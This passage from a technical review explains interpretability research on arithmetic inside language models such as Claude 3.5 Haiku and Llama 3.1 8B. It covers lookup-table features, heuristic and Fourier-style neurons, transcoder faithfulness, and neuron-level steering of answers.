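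A feature can still detect one pair of last digits, such as 6 and 9, in a single step. Later features can then combine the ten pairs whose sums end in 5, such as 6 and 9, 7 and 8, or 1 and 4.

The argument shows that such features need an intermediate step, but not that this step must be a lookup table. The modular-addition networks that Yip and colleagues studied are subject to the same constraint, yet they don't store separate pairs of digits. Gated neurons, like those in Llama, can avoid the constraint because they multiply two quantities read from their input. For example, if $s$ is a whole-number sum, the product $(s-4.5)(5.5-s)$ is positive only when $s$ is 5.

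### Suppressing one pathway at a time

The researchers tested the graph on the real model by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the features for the rough size of either operand weakened the rough pathway but not the last-digit pathway.

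Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits of these answers. The answer 98 keeps the correct tens digit and has the last digit of 9 plus 9, as though the model had used the remaining 9 twice. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" didn't produce the same pattern, since the answer was 91 and 6 plus 6 would end in 2.

Reversing the 6-and-9 feature spread the model's prediction over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the rough pathway remained and nothing selected the last digit. Changes in the answer are better evidence than changes in intermediate features, because the intervention method guarantees some of the intermediate changes.

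### The same feature in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-and-9 feature active in ordinary documents, many of which required addition without containing a written sum. One was a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. One observation began at 6 minutes past the hour, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that it ended at 45 minutes past. Another was a table of costs that rose by about 9,000 per row, where the entry after 26,880 began with 35.

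The most detailed example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five recognisable features from the simple sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0.

The researchers then replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature. Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the feature's proposed role implies this specific wrong answer. Suppressing the 6-and-9 feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on later features for the sum.

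Haiku can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate value. For "(4+5)*3", the features for 4 plus 5 directly promote the answer "9", but they also activate later features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27. The researchers leave open how Haiku recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

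### What reuse implies for the word "heuristic"

The 6-and-9 feature is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, because it narrows down the answer without determining it. The word usually means a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, but a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. People use the same memorised fact when they add in columns. A lookup table can therefore be part of an algorithm, and whether Haiku has such an algorithm depends on how its features work together.

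The model reuses the same lookup-table feature in different contexts, which counts against the idea that each rule is tied to a particular form of prompt. In the *Polymer* citation, one of the two numbers never appears in the text, and the model has to supply it from stored information about the journal. The feature works more like a shared subroutine that can take its inputs from different sources. It also comes after the features for operands and before those for sums, and this ordering fits poorly with the phrase "bag of heuristics".

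The evidence for reuse is still limited. The researchers tested the feature's causal role outside written sums in only one case, a citation. For the other cases, they relied on their interpretation of the surrounding text.

Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics. They match their operand and sum features to the operand and result heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons, and they add lookup-table features as the link between them. Across the 10,000 problems, they found that the features connect in the same order of operand, lookup and sum. But many features also promote their own prediction directly, and almost none represents the full answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses several intermediate heuristics instead of one coherent procedure.

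"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's work as complementary, because they start from how the model represents numbers, while the paper starts from the steps of the calculation. It describes the features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and says some have operand plots like those of the neurons in GPT-J. It also says that a few important features, such as one for numbers that start with 9, have no Fourier description. A full Fourier transform could still reproduce such a feature, but the few periods in the helix would describe it badly.

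### Could the tool have created the table?

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately while computing it by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of the less important periodic features may be artefacts.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn features that the original network lacks. The network in the paper computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, and a transcoder normally recovers this method. But when one input, with three values of 1 and the rest 0, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that exact input, although the network has no such unit. Memorising the input lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty because one active feature largely replaces three.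 Olah also points out that many separate features can approximate a continuous shape. If Haiku stored last digits on a circle, a transcoder might therefore divide the circle into ten pieces.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a problem even closer to the addition case. The researchers built a two-layer network that first compares two pairs of binary inputs and then checks whether both pairs differ. According to their online account, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but learned a lookup table in the first layer and skipped the second step. Training favours such shortcuts because an active feature can write to later layers with little extra penalty. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, cross-layer transcoders also relied heavily on the earliest layers, but this is only indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits in those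 models.

Anthropic's interventions address part of the objection. The swap changed 1995 to 1998 in the real model, so the model's later layers do respond to the feature's output. But the swap doesn't show how Haiku normally computes the last digit. Even if Haiku computed it by combining angles, inserting a vector that represents "ends in 8" could turn 1995 into 1998.

### Similar features in Llama's own neurons

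One way to avoid the problem is to look for the same features without training a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Ameisen and colleagues had found that their transcoder outperformed neurons on every measure, but they had kept only the most active neurons for the comparison, which Arora and colleagues consider an unfair test. On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced circuits through all the MLP neurons and reached nearly full faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Circuits made of learned features from sparse autoencoders, a tool related to transcoders, were about as small.

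For addition, they used the same 10,000 pairs of operands as Anthropic, phrased as instructions. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the five highest logits from its activation and a gradient. They then scored how well this contribution separates, for example, sums that end in 1 from all others. The score is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random sum that ends in 1 than on a random sum that doesn't, so a neuron that can't separate them would score about 0.5. A score near 0 is also informative, because it means that the neuron reliably contributes less on sums that end in 1.

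For each of the ten last digits, some neurons score at least 0.9. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 scores 0.999 for sums that end in 1. On average, it accounts for 2.40 per cent of the logit total on those sums and 0.04 per cent on others. This contrast looks more like a switch than a wave, since a cosine of period 10 would still be at 81 per cent of its peak for sums that end in 0 or 2. But the percentages reflect the neuron's effect on the leading answers as well as its activation, so they don't give the shape of the activation.

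To check for false positives, the researchers repeated the search for residues modulo every number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but nothing above chance for residues modulo 3, 7 or 9. The divisors they found match the short periods in the helix, but they are also natural for numbers written in base 10, so this result fits both accounts.

Neurons for the tens digit were also common, but their patterns were noisier. Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons may approximate the size of the sum, as the rough pathway does in Haiku, instead of computing the digit.

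Some of the neurons may also work outside written sums. An automatic system had already described what activates each one in ordinary text. For a neuron that responds to sums ending in 7, the description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. For one that responds to a tens digit of 6, it mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was US president for much of the 1960s. The researchers did not test whether the neurons help the model predict dates.

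These neurons are part of the model itself, so they can't be artefacts of a transcoder. Arora and colleagues credit Nikankin and colleagues with finding the same kinds of neuron earlier, and say their own contribution is evidence that the neurons affect the answer. Their existence makes it much less likely that Haiku's features for the last digit and rough size of a sum are artefacts, although the evidence comes from a different model.

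The lookup-table features remain less certain. Arora and colleagues searched only for properties of the sum, so a neuron for the last digits 6 and 9 would not have stood out. Nikankin and colleagues' rules concern a single operand or the result, so their algorithm might leave such a neuron unlabeled. To find one, researchers would have to test pairs of last digits and check that the neuron responds to 36+59 but not to 37+58, which has the same sum.

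## Later tests of heuristic neurons

Baeumel and colleagues had already sorted Llama 3 8B's neurons by pairs of digits in 2025, although they were not looking for lookup tables. They asked whether the model computes the units, tens and hundreds of an answer in separate groups of neurons, even though it reads and writes a number such as 578 as a single token.

### Neuron groups for units, tens and hundreds

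Baeumel and colleagues gave the model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, each after one worked example. They left out every problem that involved carrying, so no digit of an answer depended on the digits to its right.

A neuron that helps with the units should behave alike on 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211, which all add 7 and 1 in the units place. The researchers therefore sorted the prompts by their pair of units digits and gave each neuron a Fisher score:

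$$F=\frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the average and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is its overall average. The score is high if the activation differs between pairs but varies little within each pair. A score of 0.5 means that the digit pair accounts for a third of the variation in the neuron's activation. The researchers calculated the same score for the tens and the hundreds, and put every neuron that scored above a threshold into the group for that digit.

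They then patched one group at a time. For example, 347+231 is 578 and 261+512 is 773. If they copy only the units group from the second sum into the first, the answer should become 573. Each test used 200 pairs of problems with one number in common. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the intended combination of digits:

| Model | Operator | Units (%) | Tens (%) | Hundreds (%) |
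|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers tried seven thresholds for each group and report the best one. Even so, a patch unrelated to digits would rarely produce the intended number, so the groups have separate effects.

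The separation is far from complete. When the researchers patched the units group on additions in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the intended answer gained 31. Another 11 points went to the number with both its tens and units digits from the other sum. About 30 points went to tokens that match no combination of the two answers' digits.

For addition, the tens group works least well in both Llama models. This agrees with Arora and colleagues, who found noisier neurons for the tens digit than for the last digit in Llama 3.1 8B. But in OLMo 2 7B, the tens group works as well as the others.

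To test carrying, Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from "347+415=", where 7 and 5 make 12, into "347+231=". The answer 572 gained much more probability than 582, so the units group supplied the 2 without the carried 1. We would expect this if Llama, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates the size of a sum from the full numbers, because the units neurons would not need to represent a carry. The researchers conclude only that separate mechanisms probably handle carrying.

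They also plotted the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each group and layer, and many of these follow rules like those in the bag of heuristics. In the units group, neuron 425 in layer 15 responds when the second number ends in 2, and neuron 2862 in layer 21 responds when the result ends in 6. In the hundreds group, neuron 2705 in layer 23 responds to results from 900 to 999. Unlike Haiku's lookup-table features, none of the neurons they describe responds to one particular pair of digits.

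In this study, neurons with related rules affect the same part of the answer, which is more organisation than the word "bag" suggests. The rules could still be independent. If every units neuron promoted numbers with a certain last digit and had no influence on any other neuron, patching all of them together would still change the last digit and leave the other digits alone.

### Why the counts range from 1.5 to 60 per cent

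In Llama 3 8B, the digit groups for addition cover about 8,600 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer (60.3 per cent). Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent. Both counts can be right because the two teams selected neurons by different criteria.

Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer. A Fisher score depends only on a neuron's activation, not on its value vector or on what later layers do with its output. Every neuron at the equals sign reads a residual stream that contains both numbers, so its activation will often vary with their digits whether or not it affects the answer.

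Noise alone doesn't explain the wide count. With 1,000 additions, a neuron unrelated to the units digits would score about 0.06 on average, and the thresholds for the Llama 3 8B groups were between 0.5 and 0.9. So most of a layer's neurons contain information about digits, but the calculation needs very few of them. The patching results fit this explanation, because a patch that replaces thousands of neurons will usually include the few that matter.

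The selection method also affects the comparison between addition and subtraction. Baeumel and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each operator in each layer. On average, the two lists shared 19 per cent of their neurons for the units, 9.2 per cent for the tens and 19.8 per cent for the hundreds. They conclude that the two operators use mostly distinct neurons. Nikankin and colleagues, however, found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, while the rest also mattered for at least one other operator.

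When thousands of neurons pass the test, the top 100 are only a small fraction, and slight changes in score can replace many of them. Two random lists of 100 would share only 0.7 per cent, so even the small overlap is well above chance. The figure for the tens may also be too low. In layer 15, the two tens lists share two neurons whether they contain 50 or 1,000. Random lists of 1,000 would share about 70, which suggests the longer lists were incomplete.

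Gemma 2 9B, which writes its answers one digit at a time, is an extreme case of the wide count. Its hundreds group covers 70 to 90 per cent of a layer, and no neuron passes the threshold for the units. This makes sense because the model only has to produce the first digit at the equals sign. Patching the hundreds group almost always changed that digit, but the researchers note that this is expected when a patch covers most of the layer.

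### Steering the answer to a chosen digit

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, selected neurons by their causal effects from the start and studied a much smaller set. They patched neurons one at a time in the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B, using sums of up to 999, and kept the 320 with the largest effects, which were 0.14 per cent of the neurons in those layers. Setting these 320 to zero cut accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while removing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1. The model can't add without the selected neurons, but this doesn't show that they would be enough on their own.

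Du and colleagues then applied Nikankin and colleagues' matching method, which labelled only 66 of the 320 neurons (21 per cent). The method had labelled 91 per cent of the neurons in the original study, which used hundreds of rules. Du and colleagues used 30, one for each possible digit in each place of the result, so a neuron that responds to an operand or to multiples of 8 would usually go unlabelled.

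They think the method is also weak because it considers only the prompts that activate a neuron most. A neuron could have a distinctive mid-range activation for sums that end in 7 and still fail the test. They therefore trained a linear classifier on all 320 activations, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy. This weakens the case that heuristic neurons are simple detectors, since a neuron's activation can carry information even when it isn't at its highest.

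The classifier gives each neuron a weight for each digit, and the researchers used these weights to choose which neurons to edit. For example, they tried to make the model answer "120+16=" with 137 instead of 136. They set the top 50 neurons for a last digit of 6 to zero, and set the top 50 for a last digit of 7 to their average values on sums that end in 7.

Such edits succeeded 81.4 per cent of the time across all pairs of last digits, and 68.1 per cent of the time for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit, they succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time, even with 100 neurons, and almost never worked if the original answer was below 200.

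Steering is a stricter test than a knockout, as is the feature swap in Haiku, because the neurons' proposed roles predict which wrong digit should appear. Steering also corrected 213 of 388 answers with a wrong last digit, although the experimenters had to know the right digit to choose the edit.

The results are weaker in other models and for subtraction. The success rate for last digits was 49.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 42.3 per cent in Llama 3 70B. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, it was 61.4 per cent, with 150 neurons instead of 50.

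### Neighbouring digits are easier to swap

Changing a last digit of 0 to a 1 succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time, but changing it to a 4 succeeded only 29.9 per cent of the time. The two rates should be about the same if each last digit had its own unrelated set of neurons.

The pattern is clearest if we place the digits on a circle, with 9 next to 0. Averaged over all the pairs that Du and colleagues tested, the success rate falls with distance. It is 96 per cent for neighbours, 93 per cent for digits two steps apart, 78 per cent at three steps, 68 per cent at four, and 62 per cent for digits on opposite sides. Changing a 9 to a 0 worked 99.4 per cent of the time.

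A wave of period 10 would produce this pattern, because neighbouring digits have similar positions on it. Du and colleagues mention the helix as a possible explanation and leave it for future work. The target digit matters as well as the distance, since a change to 3 succeeded at least 82 per cent of the time from every other digit, while a change to 4 averaged 59 per cent.

The scoring may also fail to distinguish a circular representation of numbers from an ordinary number line. Du and colleagues describe a success as an answer that fits the target pattern. If they checked only the last digit, a shift from 139 to 140 would count as changing a 9 to a 0, even though the answer moved just one step along the line.

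The edits succeeded 77 per cent of the time when the old and new tens digits were both even or both odd, and 61 per cent of the time otherwise. Numbers that differ by a multiple of 20 have the same position on a circle of period 20, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found a wave with this period in Llama 3.1 8B. The two findings are consistent, but Du and colleagues did not test whether their neurons carry such a wave.

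These regularities are evidence against the claim that the rules are unrelated to one another, but weaker evidence about how the model computes the sum. The two neurons in the paper's main example are in layers 28 and 30, well after the answer becomes readable, so they may belong to the output stage.

### Symbols, words and code

Both of these studies used bare sums. Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same neurons matter when a problem appears as a short story or as Python code. The format made a large difference to Llama 3 8B's accuracy on their multiplications, which was 96.9 per cent in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in words.

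The researchers studied Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. For each format and operator, they used gradients on problems the model solved to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer. They then patched each neuron and kept the 200 with the largest effects.

In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were on all three lists for addition, about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of the same size would share fewer than one neuron on average. The answer also became readable at the same layer in every format.

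The team then held all neurons in the last 16 layers except the shared ones at their average activations. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the model's faithfulness once the lists reached between 100 and 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons sharply reduced faithfulness, while removing random neurons had little effect.

The evidence that these neurons follow the same rules in each format is weaker. The matching method labelled 594 of the 784 addition neurons, and 96 per cent of those had a label in all three formats. The researchers' overall range of 94 to 100 per cent therefore excludes shared neurons that fit no rule.

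For addition, 53.9 per cent of the labelled neurons had exactly the same rule families in all three formats, compared with 5.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. For subtraction, the figures were 23.5 and 0.9 per cent. Both match rates are far above chance, but the families are broad. One family covers all rules about the residue of the result, so a neuron could respond to multiples of 8 in symbols and multiples of 5 in code and still count as a match.

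### Repairing failed sums

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solves in one format and fails in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. For multiplication it corrected 80 to 85 per cent, and copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

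The researchers conclude that most failures come from the wrong activations in a common circuit, not from a different circuit. The experiment shows only that the later layers can use the same code in either format, not where the failed calculation went wrong. The copied activations come from a run that had already solved the same problem, and they include those of neurons that respond to the result, so the patch may simply supply the answer. A more informative test would copy only the activations of neurons that respond to a single operand and check whether the model then completes the sum.

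Other models also seem to reuse their arithmetic components across formats. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared the connections between attention heads and MLP layers in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. The models relied on similar connections to calculate with numerals and with number words, but on different ones to spell out the same expression without calculating it.

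Like the reused features in Haiku, the shared neurons are consistent with a common stage of calculation that begins once the model has identified which numbers to combine. But this doesn't show whether that stage is a single procedure or a set of independent rules, because a model could reuse either.

### An addition group from an automatic search

All three studies chose their neurons by running the model on arithmetic problems. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched much more widely, running Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and grouping neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions. They added a smaller set of prompts for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so earlier findings partly guided the search.

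One of the groups consists of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that support addition. In one example, a text mentions 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, and the model has to supply the number of remaining cases. Removing the eight neurons changed its prediction from "three" to "four".

The group was also sufficient within its two layers on a range of addition prompts, since the prediction stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers except a few that are important for many kinds of text. So few neurons were enough partly because the test left every other layer intact. But these neurons are in the layers where the sum first becomes readable, so they are less likely than Du and colleagues' late neurons to belong only to the output stage.

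Shilov and colleagues also have a method that could test whether neurons work independently. They took a group of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" and removed every possible combination of them. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference, but removing several disrupted the prediction, a pattern they call redundant voting. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction. They describe redundant voting only for the vowel group, so it remains unclear how the eight addition neurons work together.

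### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no full neuron-level study of arithmetic in a model released that year. The closest is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), preliminary work that traced neurons in two recent Qwen models on 23 short prompts covering five kinds of task, one of which was arithmetic.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model, but examined directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. The researchers found 22 directions near the end of the network that let them replace one answer with another. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier features accounted for 23 per cent of this effect, compared with 84 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4 writes its answers digit by digit, so the difference may come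 from its tokenizer rather than its more recent training.

Juan and colleagues also used the directions they had found for one operator to change answers to problems with the other. When both problems were text or both were images, this recovered 77.3 per cent of the original effect on average. Addition and subtraction in this model therefore share much of their code for the result, whether or not the same neurons produce it.

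## Twenty-eight addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Studies of arithmetic usually examine either directions in the residual stream or single neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Sheridan Feucht, Tal Haklay and colleagues examined both. They traced the geometry of Llama 3.1 8B's representations to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18. Each neuron follows a simple numerical pattern, as heuristic neurons do, and together they produce the waves that the Fourier account describes.

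### Months, weekdays and hours

The researchers used four tasks. One was plain addition of two numbers from 1 to 100. The other three asked questions such as what month is six months after August, what day is three days after Friday, and what time is four hours after 13:00. In these three, the number to add (the offset) went up to twice the length of the cycle, so up to 24 for months.

A model could answer the question about August by rotation. If the months lie on a circle, six months is half a turn, so the model can get from August to February without computing a number larger than 12. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave some reason to expect this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, where they found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent weekdays and months on circles. Moving a day to another position on its circle in the early layers changed the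 answer almost as much as replacing the model's whole vector for that day.

Llama's accuracy doesn't fit rotation well. It answered every month question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the sum was larger. Passing December shouldn't matter to a model that uses rotation, because a circle has no starting point. Questions that pass December also tend to have larger offsets, which may explain part of the drop, but even with offsets of 12 or less, most errors were on questions that passed the end of the cycle.

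The circle is also missing where the calculation happens. Feucht and colleagues could find it at the month's own token in every layer. But at the last position, where the model combines the inputs, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer is already present after layer 18. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the model calculates by rotation. When Gupta and colleagues moved the model's vector for a weekday around its circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and abruptly between days. The weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them.

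### Searching for the inputs and the answer

To locate the calculation, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions that carries one chosen piece of information. Take the questions "two months after April" and "six months after October". If an experimenter copies only the starting month from the second question into the first, the model should answer with the month two months after October, which is December. The search adjusts the directions until such swaps succeed, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each swap has the form

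$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{h}_o+RR^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{h}_o)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_o$ is the residual stream for the first question and $\mathbf{h}_c$ the one for the second. The columns of $R$ are the directions, at most 16 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Swapping the starting point or the offset just before the layer 18 MLP succeeded on 93 to 99 per cent of test pairs for months, weekdays and hours. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer worked instead.

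The results for plain addition are less clear-cut. Swapping the answer after the MLP succeeded 97 per cent of the time, but swapping a single operand before it succeeded only 62 to 64 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the two numbers are already more "fused" by then, so the model may do part of the combining before this MLP.

The search trains the directions to make swaps succeed, so success on more swaps of the same kind is only moderate evidence that the model itself uses them. Stronger evidence comes from using the directions for something they weren't trained to do.

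### August as the number 8

Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=" and copied the directions for the answer, 14, into questions about months. If the model handles months as numbers, it should then answer February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18 this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own, and it worked at least 40 per cent of the time for weekdays and hours.

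They then patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model answered 14, and the patch never made a month more probable. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after the patch, so the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as 20 months after October, the patch still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases. Llama therefore computes the full sum before converting it to a month.

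The patch from months to sums sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. The researchers call this an echo, and suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it works with months because the sums are always small. The echo would also be expected from the waves found in this model. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Something else has to separate the two numbers, as the linear term does in GPT-J's helix.

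The results for weekdays are harder to interpret. With Monday as 1, the patched sums came out 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. The researchers used this shifted numbering when they patched from sums to weekdays, but in another experiment, numbering the days with Saturday as 0 worked best. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. Because they chose the numbering after seeing results, the patches are weaker evidence for weekdays than for months.

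Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, suggests in its article *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that training favours this kind of reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found another case of reuse, a group of attention heads in a larger Llama model that tracks the remaining length of sentences, tweets and tables.

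### How the researchers picked the neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose value vectors, the fixed vectors that they add to the residual stream, point largely along the directions that carry the answer. They gave each neuron $i$, with fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, a write score:

$$\omega_i=\frac{\lVert R^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the whole vector lies within those directions and 0 if none of it does. Addition has 16 directions, so a random vector would score about 0.06.

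Most neurons scored low, but a few stood out. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, or 0.2 per cent. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 addition neurons except one hours neuron, which the researchers set aside.

This method selects neurons by what they write, so the researchers tested the neurons' effect on the answer separately. In the table, "only the 28" means the researchers set every other MLP neuron in layer 18 to zero, and "reversed" means they flipped the sign of the 28 neurons' activations. Offsets stay within one cycle.

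| Task | Unchanged (%) | Only the 28 (%) | Without the 28 (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |

Removing 28 neurons lowers addition accuracy by 70 percentage points, while removing the layer's other 14,308 lowers it by 8. This is strong evidence that most of the layer's contribution to addition comes from these 28 neurons. Without them, the model still gets 24 per cent of sums right, far more than it would by guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

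With only the 28 neurons, most errors occurred when both operands were large. The researchers take this as a sign that the threshold excluded some long-period neurons, which would help the model get the size of the answer right.

The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, but they were not always enough on their own. When a question asked for the time of a flight, the model's accuracy was 39 per cent. It fell to 23 per cent without the 28 neurons, and to 20 per cent with only those neurons. Other neurons in the layer evidently matter for that wording.

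Shilov and colleagues used the 28 neurons to check their own method, which ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction. Their top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28. This overlap is useful support from a different measure, although the exact list depends on the method. The two studies come from the same company and share some authors.

### One arrow for each neuron

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall regularly as the sum increases. Feucht and colleagues divided the neurons into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5 that is most active when the sum has a particular remainder modulo 5 would count as a modulo heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' scheme.

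The researchers had trained probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum from the residual stream, for every period from 2 to 150. Each pair of probes defines a plane in which the possible sums lie on a circle. The researchers then compared each neuron's fixed vector with these planes. Neurons whose activity has period 5 write mainly to the plane for period 5, and the same holds for the other groups. The selection made it likely that the neurons would write to some of these planes, because the answer's directions overlap with them, but it did not guarantee that the period a neuron writes would match the period of its activity.

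Within one plane, a neuron's fixed vector is an arrow. The neuron's activation scales the arrow, and a negative activation reverses it. The arrows of all neurons in the group add up to a single arrow, whose angle gives the residue of the sum.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two neurons have period 5, one with its arrow at 0 degrees and the other at 90. If their activations are −0.81 and 0.59, the combined arrow points to 144 degrees, the position of residue 2, although neither neuron's own arrow points there. Llama's period-5 group has six neurons, and their combined arrow moves round the circle roughly as it should when the starting hour changes and the offset stays the same.

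This explains why reversing the activations does more damage than removing them. Removing the neurons takes away most of this layer's contribution to the circles, while reversing their signs turns every arrow by 180 degrees, so that it points to a wrong answer.

The neurons in a group also cooperate in a way that the word "bag" doesn't suggest, because they have related directions and the residue depends on their total. They could still be independent in the sense that each one computes its activation without the others, since all of them are in the same layer.

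### Four hours after 18:00

For this question the model has to add 18 and 4. The table shows the angles that an exact calculation would give on each circle, after removing full turns.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 | Residue of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22 |
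| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22 |

On the circle of period 5, for example, 216 and 288 degrees add up to 504, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. The neurons with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 were strongly active on this question, and each group's combined arrow pointed close to the correct angle. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 contributed almost nothing.

The four active groups can't determine the answer alone, because they fit not only 22 but also 2, 42 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 20. Since 02:00 and 22:00 are both possible times, the model needs some information about the answer's size from elsewhere. It could come from other neurons in layer 18, including long-period ones that the threshold may have missed, or from earlier and later layers. The 28 neurons therefore explain the last digit better than they explain the whole sum.

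In exact arithmetic, the circle of period 20 would make the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 unnecessary, because a number's residue modulo 20 determines the other three residues. Goodfire calls the need for small circles "something of an open question" and suggests that large circles are too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring numbers. Zhou and colleagues made a similar suggestion for GPT-2-XL.

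### Odd and even

The researchers could test this with the period-2 group, which has just two neurons. Neuron 10297 is active when one number is even and the other odd, and neuron 1712 only when both are even. Their fixed vectors point in almost the same direction within the space for the answer, but neuron 1712 always has a negative activation, so the two push the answer in opposite directions.

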